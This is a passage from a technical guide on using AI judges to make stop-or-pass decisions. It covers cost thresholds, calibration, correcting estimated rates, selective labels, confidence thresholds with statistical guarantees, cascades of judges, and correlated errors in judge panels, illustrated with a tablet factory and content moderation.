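p > C_stop / (C_stop + C_miss)

With €20,000 for a wrong stop and €1,000,000 for a wrong pass, the threshold is 20,000 / 1,020,000, or about 2%.

In the example where 1% of batches are faulty, a stopped batch has a 24% chance of being faulty and a passed batch has a 0.05% chance. The threshold lies between these two figures, so the factory is right to act on both verdicts. Wrong stops cost the factory €5.94 million and wrong passes cost it €5 million. Shipping every batch would cost €100 million, and holding every batch would cost €198 million.

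With those error rates and that base rate, the judge makes 3.1 wrong stops for each right one, so stopping is justified if a wrong pass does more than 3.1 times as much harm as a wrong stop. A platform that considers a wrongful suspension as bad as a missed violation should suspend an account only when a violation is at least 50% likely. Only about 24% of this judge's stops are right, so a judge like it should not suspend accounts on that platform without a further check.

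The formula also works in reverse, to show how much worse an existing threshold implies one error is than the other. If the judge's probabilities are accurate, the factory's original hold threshold of 0.90 implies that a wrong stop is nine times as bad as a wrong pass, and a batch with an even chance of being faulty would ship. Mahmood and colleagues' setting of 0.40 implies that a missed defect is only 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm, which seems low when the defect can reach a patient.

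The two costs in the formula are hard to estimate. A wrongly stopped batch may cost €20,000 if other batches are in stock, but far more if stopping it causes a shortage. Reviewing stops also costs money. A platform that counts only its own losses will set C_stop too low, because the person it wrongly suspends bears most of the harm.

### Why the probabilities must be calibrated

The cost formula works only if p matches the actual frequency of faults. Among batches that the judge gives a 2% probability of a fault, about 2 in 100 should be faulty. Probabilities with this property are called calibrated. If the judge reports 1% for a group of batches of which 4% are faulty, the factory will ship them all, at an average cost of €40,000 per batch, when stopping them would have cost an average of €19,200.

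Probabilities that were accurate on a test set can be wrong in the factory because the base rate of faults differs. If half of the test batches were faulty, a reported 0.93 means a 93% chance of a fault in the test set. In a factory where 1% of batches are faulty, it means only about a 12% chance, even if faulty and sound batches otherwise look the same in both places. The factory's 2% threshold would correspond to a reported probability of about 0.66.

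A language model's stated confidence can be even less useful. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, asked GPT-5.6 Terra to predict how 500 weighted three-sided dice would fall, based only on written descriptions. On a scale from 0 to 100, its stated confidence averaged 90.9 when the description contained no information about the weighting, and 14.8 when the description was so informative that the predictions were almost exact. Sending the least confident predictions to an expert did no better than sending randomly chosen ones. The experiment covers one model on an artificial task, and stated confidence differs from the label probabilities a decision model returns. Still, the result is a good reason to check a model's stated confidence against labelled cases before using it in the cost formula.

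### Recovering the true fault rate

The factory's log shows that the judge stopped 392 batches, or 3.92%. Anyone who took this for the fault rate would overstate it almost fourfold. In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a correction for the same problem in medical screening. The observed stop rate combines right and wrong stops:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

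Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the factory, that is (0.0392 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0092 / 0.92, or 1%. The formula gives the share of batches that are faulty but doesn't identify which ones they are.

When faults are rare, the estimated fault rate depends heavily on the specificity the operator enters. Entering 96.5% instead of 97% lowers the estimate to 0.5%, and entering 97.5% raises it to 1.5%. A test on 1,000 sound batches would establish the specificity only to within about one percentage point, so the estimate could be anywhere from zero to about 2%.

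*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows the same limit in a real application. The study used an AI judge to label pairs of review comments on scientific papers as similar or not, then applied the correction. On the calibration data, which people had also labelled, the judge had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. Any observed rate below 3.2% would give a negative corrected estimate, and the researchers set such estimates to zero. The specificity figure comes from 94 pairs, three of which the judge got wrong.

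Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapted the correction to language-model judges and added confidence intervals that include the uncertainty in sensitivity and specificity. In one example, a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. If this judge marks 30% of a model's answers as correct, the corrected accuracy is zero. They calculate that narrowing the confidence interval to less than ten percentage points would take about 200 human-labelled answers, even with unlimited judge verdicts.

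The method was also tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. With GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, the correction brought the average bias close to zero for all six models tested. The intervals contained the true win rate in at least 95% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

An operator with human labels could also skip the judge and count the faults in a random sample. On Chatbot Arena, none of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues examined would have given a better estimate than this count with the same number of labels, though GPT-4.1 mini did on an easier benchmark. Using a judge compares even less favorably when faults are rare. By Lee and colleagues' formula, the corrected estimate for the tablet factory has about 3.5 times the variance of a simple count.

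*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the Rogan-Gladen correction with another method, prediction-powered inference. Suppose that inspectors test 1,000 random batches and find 11 faulty, while the judge had stopped 41 of the same batches. The judge overstated the fault rate in this sample by 3.0 points. Prediction-powered inference subtracts those 3.0 points from the judge's 3.92% stop rate for all 10,000 batches, which gives an estimated fault rate of 0.92%. Chen and colleagues prove that this method has a lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples. A tuned version gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they carry little information, so with enough data it does no worse than the human count alone.

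Lee and colleagues prefer the older Rogan-Gladen correction because it still works when the labelled cases have a different fault rate from the live ones, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Prediction-powered inference is therefore the better choice when the labels come from a random sample of live batches, and Rogan-Gladen is better when they come from a test set with extra faulty batches.

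Neither method is reliable when the judge is weak. The Rogan-Gladen formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, so a small value magnifies every error in the inputs. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared how accurately two models answered biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same sensitivity and specificity for both models put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's, with sensitivity + specificity − 1 at 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The tuned version of prediction-powered inference, with separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead as 14.9 points. In a factory, applying error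 rates measured on one product line to another could mislead in the same way.

Pinterest normally reports its labeler's figures uncorrected. Dobi and colleagues recommend the correction when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured violation rate, or when the bias approaches the smallest change the team needs to detect. Because false positives push a low rate upward, the team treats any sudden rise as suspect until experts check the items that contribute most to it.

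### How much testing a claim needs

All these calculations rely on a measured sensitivity, which is the hardest figure to obtain when faults are rare. Suppose a judge catches all n faulty items in a test. If its true miss rate is m, the probability of this result is (1 − m)^n. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for m gives a 95% upper bound on the miss rate of about 3/n. Drug-safety researchers call this the rule of three and use it when a trial finds no cases of a suspected side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30.

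To show with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 1%, a judge must catch about 300 faulty items in a row. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the exact figure as 299, for tests of whether a model produces harmful output. If the judge misses one item, the test needs about 470 faulty items. Reaching 99% confidence takes about 460 with no misses. Kim and Han had 111 faulty tablets in their test set, so even a perfect score would have shown only that the miss rate was below 2.7%.

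In a factory where 1% of batches are faulty, inspectors would have to test about 30,000 batches to find 300 faulty ones. Most operators will instead collect old failures or create faults on purpose, which is reasonable but weakens any claim about the share of faults caught. Artificial faults may be easier to catch than those that occur in production, and 300 copies of one fault give little evidence about whether other faults would be caught. Specificity is much easier to measure because sound batches are plentiful.

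### Errors that leave no record

Once a judge is running, its own decisions determine which errors the operator can find. In the factory example, the operator's knowledge depends on what happens to the batches afterwards:

| What the factory does | What it learns | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Tests stopped batches, ships the rest unchecked | 95 stops were right, 297 were wrong | The 5 wrong passes |
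| Destroys stopped batches, tests the rest | 5 passes were wrong | The 297 wrong stops |
| Destroys stopped batches, ships the rest unchecked | The judge stopped 392 batches | Both kinds of error |

This is the selective labels problem, in which earlier decisions determine which true outcomes anyone observes. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail. A detained defendant can't miss a court date, so the court never learns whether they would have turned up. In medicine, where doctors tend to order the definitive test only for patients who already look ill, the problem is called verification bias. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) found instances in content moderation, hiring and financial auditing.

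The missing outcomes usually make the judge look better than it is. If the factory tests only the stopped batches and a customer complaint reveals one of the five wrong passes, its records will show 95 of 96 known faults caught, a sensitivity of 99%. On a platform, appeals can reveal wrong stops, but only among people who appeal. Missing outcomes can also affect training. If the factory counts every destroyed batch as faulty and retrains its model on those records, the model learns to repeat its wrong stops.

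Statisticians often correct a skewed sample by giving more weight to the kinds of item it underrepresents. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) explains why this often fails here, even when the records contain every relevant variable. If the judge stops every batch made with one supplier's powder and the factory destroys them all, the factory has no tested batches made with that powder to give more weight to.

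### Random checks in both groups

The remedy is to check a random sample of stopped items and another of passed ones. The samples have to be random because inspectors who pick the batches that worry them will miss faults nobody suspects.

The factory can estimate the share of stops that were wrong from a small sample of stopped batches. If it tests 100 of its 392 stopped batches, it should find about 76 sound ones, and the estimate will be accurate to within about eight percentage points. It can test the batches while they remain on hold, so it doesn't have to ship any suspect ones.

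Passed batches need a much larger sample. The next table assumes the factory knows that 95 of its stops were right and finds no fault in the passed batches it tests.

| Passed batches tested, no fault found | Upper bound on faulty share | Faulty batches that may have shipped | Lowest plausible sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 96 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 29 | 77% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 91% |

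After 300 tests that find no faults, the factory still can't rule out that its judge misses half of all faults. Even 3,000 tests can't confirm a sensitivity of 95%. A sample that large would probably contain one or two of the five faulty batches, and if it contained two, the factory could confirm a sensitivity of only about 82%.

An operator can reduce this cost by checking riskier items more often. Pinterest draws its daily sample with a higher probability for content that a separate model considers risky, then weights each item by the inverse of its chance of selection, so an item with a 1 in 50 chance counts as fifty. At the same labeling budget, Dobi and colleagues found 6 to 11 times as many violations this way as they did when sampling by views alone. Every item must keep some chance of selection, or the blind spot returns. Favoring risky items too strongly can also widen the confidence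 interval, which in one simulation was 2.9 times wider than under a moderate setting. Pinterest has people check a random part of the same sample, so that the labeler's measured error rates apply to the content users see.

Some stops can't be checked against an outcome, because nobody can observe what a suspended user would have posted or whether a rejected applicant would have done the job well. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) addresses a similar problem in neurology, where treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery outcomes are observed. The study scores the model against the actual outcome when that is certain, and uses experts' estimates of what would have happened in the other cases. A platform could likewise ask experts to assess a random sample of suspensions, but this would measure the judge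 against expert opinion.

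## Letting only confident verdicts take effect

Under selective judgment, an AI judge's verdict takes effect only if the judge's confidence reaches a threshold. Otherwise the judge abstains, and the case goes to a stronger judge or a person. To set the threshold, the operator runs the judge on cases with known answers, records its confidence in each verdict, and picks a level above which the verdicts were accurate enough.

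Coverage is the share of cases the judge decides automatically, and the error among accepted verdicts is the share of those decisions that are wrong. A stricter confidence threshold usually lowers both, as it did when Li and colleagues sorted the decision model JEV's verdicts on 4,850 benchmark items by confidence.

| Verdicts accepted | Coverage | Error among accepted verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | about 11% |
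| Confidence of 0.9 or higher | 77% | 5.3% |
| Confidence of 1.0 | 48% | 2.2% |

JEV was right on 97.8% of the 2,332 items where it had full confidence, but on only 55.1% of the 214 items where its confidence was below 0.6. GPT-6 Astra got 69.6% of those 214 right, so they are hard items, but a stronger judge still helps. Using GPT-6 Astra on the full-confidence items would have made almost no difference, since the two judges were both right or both wrong on all but 2 of them.

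### Calibration and ranking

The expected calibration error measures how far a judge's confidence is from how often the judge is right. Researchers group verdicts by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A judge that is 90% confident in every verdict and right 70% of the time has an error of 0.20.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, found gaps of this size when GPT-4 Turbo chose the better of two chatbot answers. The model agreed with human annotators on 72% of pairs. Its calibration error was 0.217 when confidence was measured by the probability it gave its choice, and 0.215 when it was asked to state its confidence.

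For selective judgment, calibration matters less than ranking, meaning whether right verdicts get higher confidence than wrong ones. A judge that attaches 0.72 to every verdict and is right 72% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its right verdicts from its wrong ones. A judge whose confidence figures are all 20 points too high may still rank its verdicts well, and the labelled cases will show how often it is right at each confidence level. A common measure of ranking is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Confidence scores that don't help tell right verdicts from wrong ones get 0.5. GPT-4 Turbo's probabilities got 0.64 in this test, and those of Mistral 7B, a small open model, got 0.46.

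To improve the score, Jung and colleagues prompted the judge five times, each time with a few examples of one annotator's preferences, and averaged the probabilities. When these "simulated annotators" disagree, the average moves toward 50%. GPT-4 Turbo's calibration error fell to 0.095 and its AUROC rose to 0.72. But when they replaced the annotators' preferences with random ones, the calibration error was 0.113 and the AUROC was 0.71. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from averaging over varied prompts, and only a little from imitating people.

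Operators can also rescale a judge's probabilities. Temperature scaling uses a single number, fitted on labelled cases, to make all the probabilities more or less extreme. Li and colleagues fitted this number for JEV on each of three benchmarks. On new items, the rescaling improved the probabilities for HaluEval but made them worse for RewardBench and JudgeBench, so operators need to test such a correction before relying on it.

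### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

An error rate observed on labelled cases may be low by luck. Jung and colleagues therefore choose the threshold, λ, so that the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

P(verdict is wrong | confidence ≥ λ) ≤ α

Here α is the error rate the operator tolerates among accepted verdicts, and δ is the tolerated risk that an unlucky calibration sample (the labelled cases used to choose the threshold) leads to a true error rate above α. If many factories each drew their own sample and set α and δ to 10%, at least 90% of them would have a true error rate of 10% or less. The rest would exceed 10%, and no factory could tell from its own sample which group it was in.

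In an invented example, the tablet factory has 500 labelled batches. At each threshold, it counts the accepted verdicts and the errors among them. It then calculates the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, which is the highest true error rate at which the probability of getting that many errors or fewer is at least δ.

| Threshold | Accepted | Errors | Observed error | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
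| 0.99 | 60 | 2 | 3.3% | 8.6% |
| 0.95 | 150 | 8 | 5.3% | 8.5% |
| 0.90 | 240 | 16 | 6.7% | 9.2% |
| 0.85 | 300 | 25 | 8.3% | 10.8% |
| 0.80 | 350 | 34 | 9.7% | 12.1% |

The factory starts with the strictest threshold and lowers it until the bound first exceeds 10%. It settles on 0.90, which gives 48% coverage. If it looked only at the observed errors, it would choose 0.80 and get 70% coverage, but the true error there could plausibly be 12%.

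Trying many thresholds would normally make it more likely that an unsafe one passes by chance. The fixed order prevents this. The factory can end up with an unsafe threshold only if the first one on the list with a true error above 10% passes, and the probability of that is at most δ, however many thresholds are on the list.

The method also needs a minimum number of accepted cases. With α and δ at 10%, even a perfect record passes only if it covers at least 22 verdicts. With both at 5%, it must cover at least 59.

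Jung and colleagues tested the method on human preferences between summaries, using 500 labelled cases and a target of 90% agreement. They repeated the test on 1,000 random divisions of the data.

| Rule | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every GPT-4 Turbo verdict | 100% | 0% |
| Accept GPT-4 Turbo at a stated threshold of 0.90 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| Lowest threshold with an observed error below 10%, GPT-4 Turbo | 57.7% | 47.5% |
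| Upper bound, with two cheaper judges before GPT-4 Turbo | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The third rule fails about half the time because it stops where the observed error only just meets the target, so the true error is about as likely to be above the target as below it. Using the upper bound almost doubles the success rate and lowers coverage by two points, although the last rule also benefits from a different set of judges.

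### Later versions

In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) changed both the confidence score and the threshold rule. Their score, for judges that compare two answers, averages the probability the judge gives an answer over both orders of presentation. If the judge gives answer A a probability of 0.95 when it comes first and 0.15 when it comes second, the average is 0.55. Each verdict looks confident on its own, but the average is close to 0.5, so the judge abstains.

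How much it helps to let only confident verdicts take effect depends on the judge. Li and colleagues found that only 3 of the 95 JEV verdicts that changed with the order had a confidence of 0.9 or more. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 52% of the verdicts that changed had that much confidence, and averaging the two orders raised its AUROC from 0.82 to 0.91.

The threshold rule in SCOPE is simpler than an upper bound. A threshold passes if

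(errors + 1) / accepted verdicts ≤ α

In the factory example, the threshold of 0.80 just passes, with 35 / 350 = 10%, and coverage is 70% instead of 48%. But the guarantee is weaker. SCOPE keeps the error at or below α on average over all the calibration samples the operator might have drawn, while the upper bound keeps it there for at least 1 − δ of them. In the SCOPE tests with α at 10%, the average error was between 9.7% and 9.9%, so close to the limit that many individual runs must have exceeded it. An operator who will calibrate once and then stop people's accounts should prefer the upper bound's stricter guarantee.

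Badshah and colleagues report that SCOPE accepts up to 2.4 times as many verdicts as simpler methods under the same limit. The extra error in the formula can only make the rule stricter than a plain threshold, so the gain must come from the two-order score, which the simpler methods did not use.

The upper-bound method works from high confidence to low, on the assumption that errors become more common as confidence falls. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, show that this assumption often fails, and that agreement with people can fall as a judge's confidence rises. They train a small neural network to produce a better confidence score, using pairs of cases, one where the judge agreed with people and one where it didn't. The network incurs a penalty unless it scores the first case higher by a certain margin. Training also adjusts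 the margin, because a wide margin separates the cases better but is harder to achieve on noisy data.

With a tolerated error of 15% and δ at 10%, the new score met the target more often than simulated annotators on all four datasets and with both sets of judges. It needs about 3,000 extra training examples per dataset and many more calls to the judge. Under the paper's definition of the score, five annotators with five examples each can require up to 155 prompts per case.

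The success rates also show that the guarantee can fail in practice. At least 90% of runs should have met the target, but on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers, only 52% did with the new score and 47% with simulated annotators. With the judge's plain probabilities, none of the 1,000 runs did. Jin and colleagues attribute the failures to the poor ordering of the confidence scores. For a single judge and a fixed list of thresholds, though, poor ordering should only make the search stop early, at low coverage. Some other assumption probably failed too, perhaps in how the method sets thresholds for several judges in a row. An operator should therefore check the chosen threshold on fresh labelled cases before relying on the guarantee.

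*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) applies the upper bound to factual questions, where the judge must decide whether an answer is correct without a reference. If the judge isn't confident, the software runs a web search and asks the judge again with the results. The second verdict has its own confidence threshold, and the judge abstains if the verdict doesn't meet it. On one set of questions, with a tolerated error of 20%, a small judge could decide 7% of cases from memory and 82% with the search. Accuracy improved in every combination of models and questions, but in 14 to 29% of cases the search results made the judge less certain.

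The paper's formal proof covers a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the software searches all possible pairs for the one with the highest coverage. With so many pairs tried, one may again appear to meet the error limit by luck. The paper offers a version that corrects for the number of pairs but has lower coverage. In the tests, the average error stayed within the limit even without the correction.

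| Method | Cases | Tolerated error | Coverage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annotators, three judges | Chatbot Arena | 15% | 63% | 91% of runs met the target |
| SCOPE, Llama 3.1 70B | Chatbot Arena | 10% | 58% | Average error 9.9% |
| Learned score, three judges | Chatbot Arena | 15% | 56% | 93% of runs met the target |
| Learned score, three judges | HH-RLHF | 15% | 37% | 52% of runs met the target |
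| Web search, Qwen3 14B | HotpotQA (factual questions) | 10% | 26% | Average error 8% |

The table shows how much error these studies allow, but it can't be used to rank the methods because the judges and data differ. At an error limit of 5%, coverage drops sharply. SCOPE with Llama 3.1 70B could decide only 7% of the cases in MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, and the web-search method could decide at most 21% of any of its question sets. Most of these judges are several generations old, and JEV's figures suggest that current ones would do better on easy material.

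### Escalating to a stronger judge

In a cascade, a cheap judge evaluates every case, and those below the confidence threshold go to a more expensive judge rather than straight to a person. Jung and colleagues set a target of 80% agreement on Chatbot Arena, where GPT-4 Turbo alone reached 77.8%. A cascade of Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo met the target by abstaining on 22% of cases, and it cost 21.5% as much as GPT-4 Turbo. This cascade used one simulated annotator. In a test with a stricter target, using five raised coverage by only about two points and made the cascade 2.8 times as expensive per case as a single GPT-4 Turbo call.

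Li and colleagues built a cascade that never abstains. JEV judges each pair of answers in both orders, and if its averaged confidence is below 0.9, GPT-6 decides. They set this threshold using 96 labelled pairs before testing it on 1,610 others.

| Test pairs | Escalated | JEV alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Cost relative to GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 25% | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 27% |
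| JudgeBench (270) | 65% | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 67% |
| All (1,610) | 31% | 90.9% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 41% |

The cascade beat GPT-6 by 0.9 points overall because the two judges make some different mistakes and 85% of JEV's errors were among the less confident verdicts that the cascade escalated. But five-sixths of the pairs come from RewardBench, where JEV is as good as GPT-6. On JudgeBench, the cascade was slightly less accurate than GPT-6 and cost only a third less.

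A cheap model can be a poor first judge if it is overconfident. With the same procedure, cascades that started with GPT-OSS 120B or Gemini 3 Flash scored 7.4 and 4.4 points lower than GPT-6 on JudgeBench. The first judge's confidence was too high on pairs it got wrong, so those pairs never reached the second judge. More expensive models can be overconfident too. When each judge saw a pair only once, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a confidence of 0.9 or more on 68% of its JudgeBench errors, compared with 12% for JEV.

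Li and colleagues then ran the whole procedure live on 570 pairs from two new sets, chosen because JEV is weak on them. JEV alone scored 76.1%. The cascade matched GPT-6 at 90.2%, but it escalated 74% of the pairs and saved only a quarter of the cost. It saved almost no time, with a median of 1.87 seconds per pair against 1.91 for GPT-6. A cascade can protect accuracy when the first judge is poor, but most of the money then goes to the second judge.

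### Setting the threshold with 100 labels

The live test used thresholds of 0.95 for one set and 0.99 for the other, both stricter than 0.9. These came from a rule that compares the cascade with GPT-6 on labelled pairs. Each pair scores +1 if only the cascade is right, −1 if only GPT-6 is right, and 0 otherwise. The operator wants the least strict threshold at which the cascade loses no more than two points.

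A simple rule requires only that the average score be at least −0.02. In 2,000 simulated draws of labelled pairs, this rule chose a threshold that lost more than two points about 45% of the time, and more labels didn't help. The rule always chooses the most permissive threshold the estimate allows, so it tends to choose one right at the limit or one whose sample happened to look good.

The lower-bound rule requires a pessimistic estimate to stay within the limit:

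average − 1.645 × standard deviation / √n ≥ −0.02

Suppose that on 100 labelled pairs the cascade loses two to GPT-6 and wins none. The average is −0.02, so the simple rule accepts the threshold. The standard deviation is 0.14, so the lower bound is −0.043 and the second rule rejects it. Even one loss with no wins gives a lower bound of −0.026 and a rejection. With about 100 labels, the second rule accepts a threshold only if the cascade loses almost no pairs or its wins outweigh its losses. This margin cut the risk of losing more than two points to about 5%. Choosing a separate threshold for each benchmark cut it to 0.6%, because losses on JudgeBench were no longer averaged with results on easy RewardBench pairs.

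The formula is too optimistic when the cascade neither wins nor loses any pairs, because the standard deviation and the lower bound are then both zero. By the rule of three, the true loss rate could still be as high as 3% after 100 pairs without a loss. The simulation also drew its labelled pairs and test pairs from the same pool, which real operators can't do.

### What the guarantee leaves out

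An error rate among accepted verdicts combines wrong stops and wrong passes. In the earlier example of 10,000 batches, the judge made 302 errors, or 3%. A guarantee of at most 5% errors would let all its verdicts take effect, although 76% of its stops are wrong. An operator who cares about wrong stops has to calibrate on stop verdicts alone, so that α limits the share of stops that are wrong. The mathematics is the same, but with α and δ both at 10%, the labelled cases must include at least 22 stops, even if every one is right.

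The limit also applies to the average error rate, and verdicts closest to the threshold are wrong more often than average. In the factory's table, lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 adds 50 verdicts, of which 9 (18%) are wrong, although the error rate across all verdicts that take effect is below 10%. If the operator knows what each kind of error costs, the cost formula for individual cases is a better guide to those 50 verdicts than the average.

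A cascade can meet its target overall and still do badly on a whole group of cases. When Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol as the second judge, their simple rule set the threshold at 0.7. The cascade gained 0.8 points on RewardBench and lost 4.8 on JudgeBench. Over all the pairs it lost about 0.1 points, well within the two-point tolerance. A platform could likewise meet its overall target while making many more errors about users who write in one dialect. To rule this out, it would have to label enough cases from that group and calibrate on them separately.

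All the guarantees require new cases to come from the same source as the calibration sample. A sample in which half the batches are faulty doesn't qualify if 1% of real batches are faulty, and neither does one that leaves out the batches the factory destroyed. Small departures from this requirement may be harmless. Jung and colleagues calibrated on answers from some chatbots and tested on answers from others, and still met the target in more than 90% of runs. Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches after about three months, when most of the results had changed, and the error stayed within the limit. Neither test involved people who were trying to get past the judge.

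An "error" in these guarantees is a disagreement with the labels. For Jung and colleagues, the labels are human preferences, and on Chatbot Arena each comes from a single person. A guarantee of 85% agreement therefore doesn't mean that 85% of verdicts are true. In the web-search study, another AI model labelled answers as correct or incorrect by comparing them with reference answers. With those labels and a tolerated error of 15%, one judge could decide 56% of cases on one question set. It could decide none when the labels required the same wording as the reference.

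AI judges can be wrong even when their confidence is high. On RM-Bench pairs where the wrong answer was the more elaborate one, JEV was wrong in 26 of the 151 cases where its confidence was between 0.90 and 0.95. When both answers had the same style, it was wrong in 7 of 136. A confidence threshold calibrated on pairs with the same style would let through too many errors on pairs where the wrong answer is more elaborate.

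The extreme case is Li and colleagues' test on general answers without a source, where all three judges were near chance despite an average confidence of 0.91 to 0.96. JEV's AUROC there was 0.498, so its confidence was no help in telling right verdicts from wrong ones. An operator who accepted every verdict with a confidence of at least 0.9 would let many of these take effect. If the operator had labelled cases of this kind, the upper-bound method would almost certainly find no acceptable threshold and leave every case to someone else.

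Someone still has to decide the cases the judges leave undecided, and the guarantee doesn't cover those decisions. Jung and colleagues collected extra human opinions on Chatbot Arena and found that, on average, 90% of people sided with the majority on pairs their judges decided, compared with 82% on pairs the judges left undecided. Reviewers therefore tend to receive the cases on which people disagree more. In the tablet factory, someone must also choose what happens to an undecided batch while it waits for review. If the warehouse keeps it back until a manager is free, an abstention has the same immediate effect as a hold.

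## Whether more judges make the verdict safer

A confidence threshold doesn't help when a judge is confidently wrong. One remedy is to ask several judges and let a verdict take effect only if enough of them agree, but this helps less if the judges make the same mistakes.

### Three judges and a shared mistake

Suppose that each of three judges gets 10% of batches wrong, and that their mistakes are unrelated. The majority is wrong when exactly two judges are wrong or all three are:

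3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The panel therefore gets 2.8% of batches wrong, and a panel of five such judges would get only 0.9% wrong.

Now suppose that 5% of batches have something about them that misleads every judge, such as a misleading photograph. On the other 95%, each judge independently errs 5% of the time. Each judge is still wrong on almost 10% of batches, about half of them for the shared reason, but the majority is now wrong on

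0.05 + 0.95 × (3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³) = 0.057

That is 5.7%, twice the figure for unrelated mistakes. Two more judges would lower it only to 5.1%, and no number of judges could bring it below 5%.

Safety engineers have long dealt with this problem. A chemical plant may have three pressure sensors and shut down when any two report danger, an arrangement called two-out-of-three voting. One broken sensor then can't cause a needless shutdown or prevent a necessary one. But the arrangement fails if one fault affects several sensors at once, such as when a technician calibrates all three wrongly. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and they estimate how often it happens before they rely on the extra sensors. Three AI judges that read the same record against the same criteria could fail together because of a flaw in either, and similar training data may be another common cause.

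### One, two or three votes

The operator also has to decide how many votes are needed to stop an item. The next table uses the earlier example of 10,000 batches, 1% of them faulty, with judges that each have 95% sensitivity and 97% specificity. In the last two columns, half of each judge's errors come from causes that mislead all three judges.

| Votes needed to stop a batch | Wrong stops, unrelated errors | Wrong passes, unrelated errors | Wrong stops, half shared | Wrong passes, half shared |
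|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 297 | 5 | 297 | 5 |
| One of three | 865 | 0.01 | 587 | 2.5 |
| Two of three | 26 | 0.7 | 155 | 2.7 |
| Three of three | 0.3 | 14.3 | 149 | 9.8 |

If one vote is enough to stop a batch, faulty batches rarely get through, but any judge's false alarm stops a sound one. Requiring all three votes stops fewer sound batches, but lets a faulty one through if any judge misses the fault. At the earlier costs of €20,000 for a wrong stop and €1,000,000 for a wrong pass, requiring two of three votes is the cheapest rule here. It costs about €1.2 million if the judges' errors are unrelated and €5.8 million if half are shared, compared with €10.9 million for a single judge. A panel can therefore be worth having even when its judges share many of their mistakes, but an operator who assumes they share none will greatly underestimate what those mistakes cost.

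The assumption that the judges' errors are unrelated matters most when their vote is unanimous. If it holds, a batch that all three vote to stop has a 99.7% chance of being faulty. That chance falls to 38% if half their errors are shared, because almost all wrong unanimous stops then come from shared errors.

### How often real judges share mistakes

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) measured the overlap on 5,003 judgments, each applying one criterion to one text. The texts came from nine test sets with human labels and included chemistry answers, chatbot replies about health, essays by English learners and short dialogues. The judges were two decision models, JEV and Perplexity's Decider, and three lower-priced language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All five received the same criteria.

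Rao and Callison-Burch took the 12 errors on which a decision model was most confident from each of the seven test sets that use graded scales, 84 errors in all. They then counted how often the three language models gave the same wrong answer. For comparison, they calculated how often each language model gives that answer on other items with the same criterion and human label. This baseline already allows for shared habits such as harsh marking.

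| | JEV's confident errors | The Decider's confident errors |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model verdicts that repeat the error | 242 of 252 (96.0%) | 218 of 252 (86.5%) |
| Expected if errors were independent | 50.3% | 47.9% |
| Errors repeated by the median of the three | 82 of 84 | 73 of 84 |

A vote among the three language models would therefore have confirmed nearly all of JEV's confident errors. Sending cases to a person whenever the judges disagreed would have helped little, since all three language models gave JEV's wrong answer on 76 of those 84 errors. When Rao and Callison-Burch replaced each language model with a more expensive one from the same developer, 94.8% of the verdicts still repeated JEV's errors.

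The overlap is smaller across all of JEV's errors, but it still exceeds the expected figure on every graded test set. The excess is 19 to 34 points on six of them and 9 points on the essays. The overlap is largest where JEV is most confident, and those verdicts are the ones that take effect under a confidence threshold.

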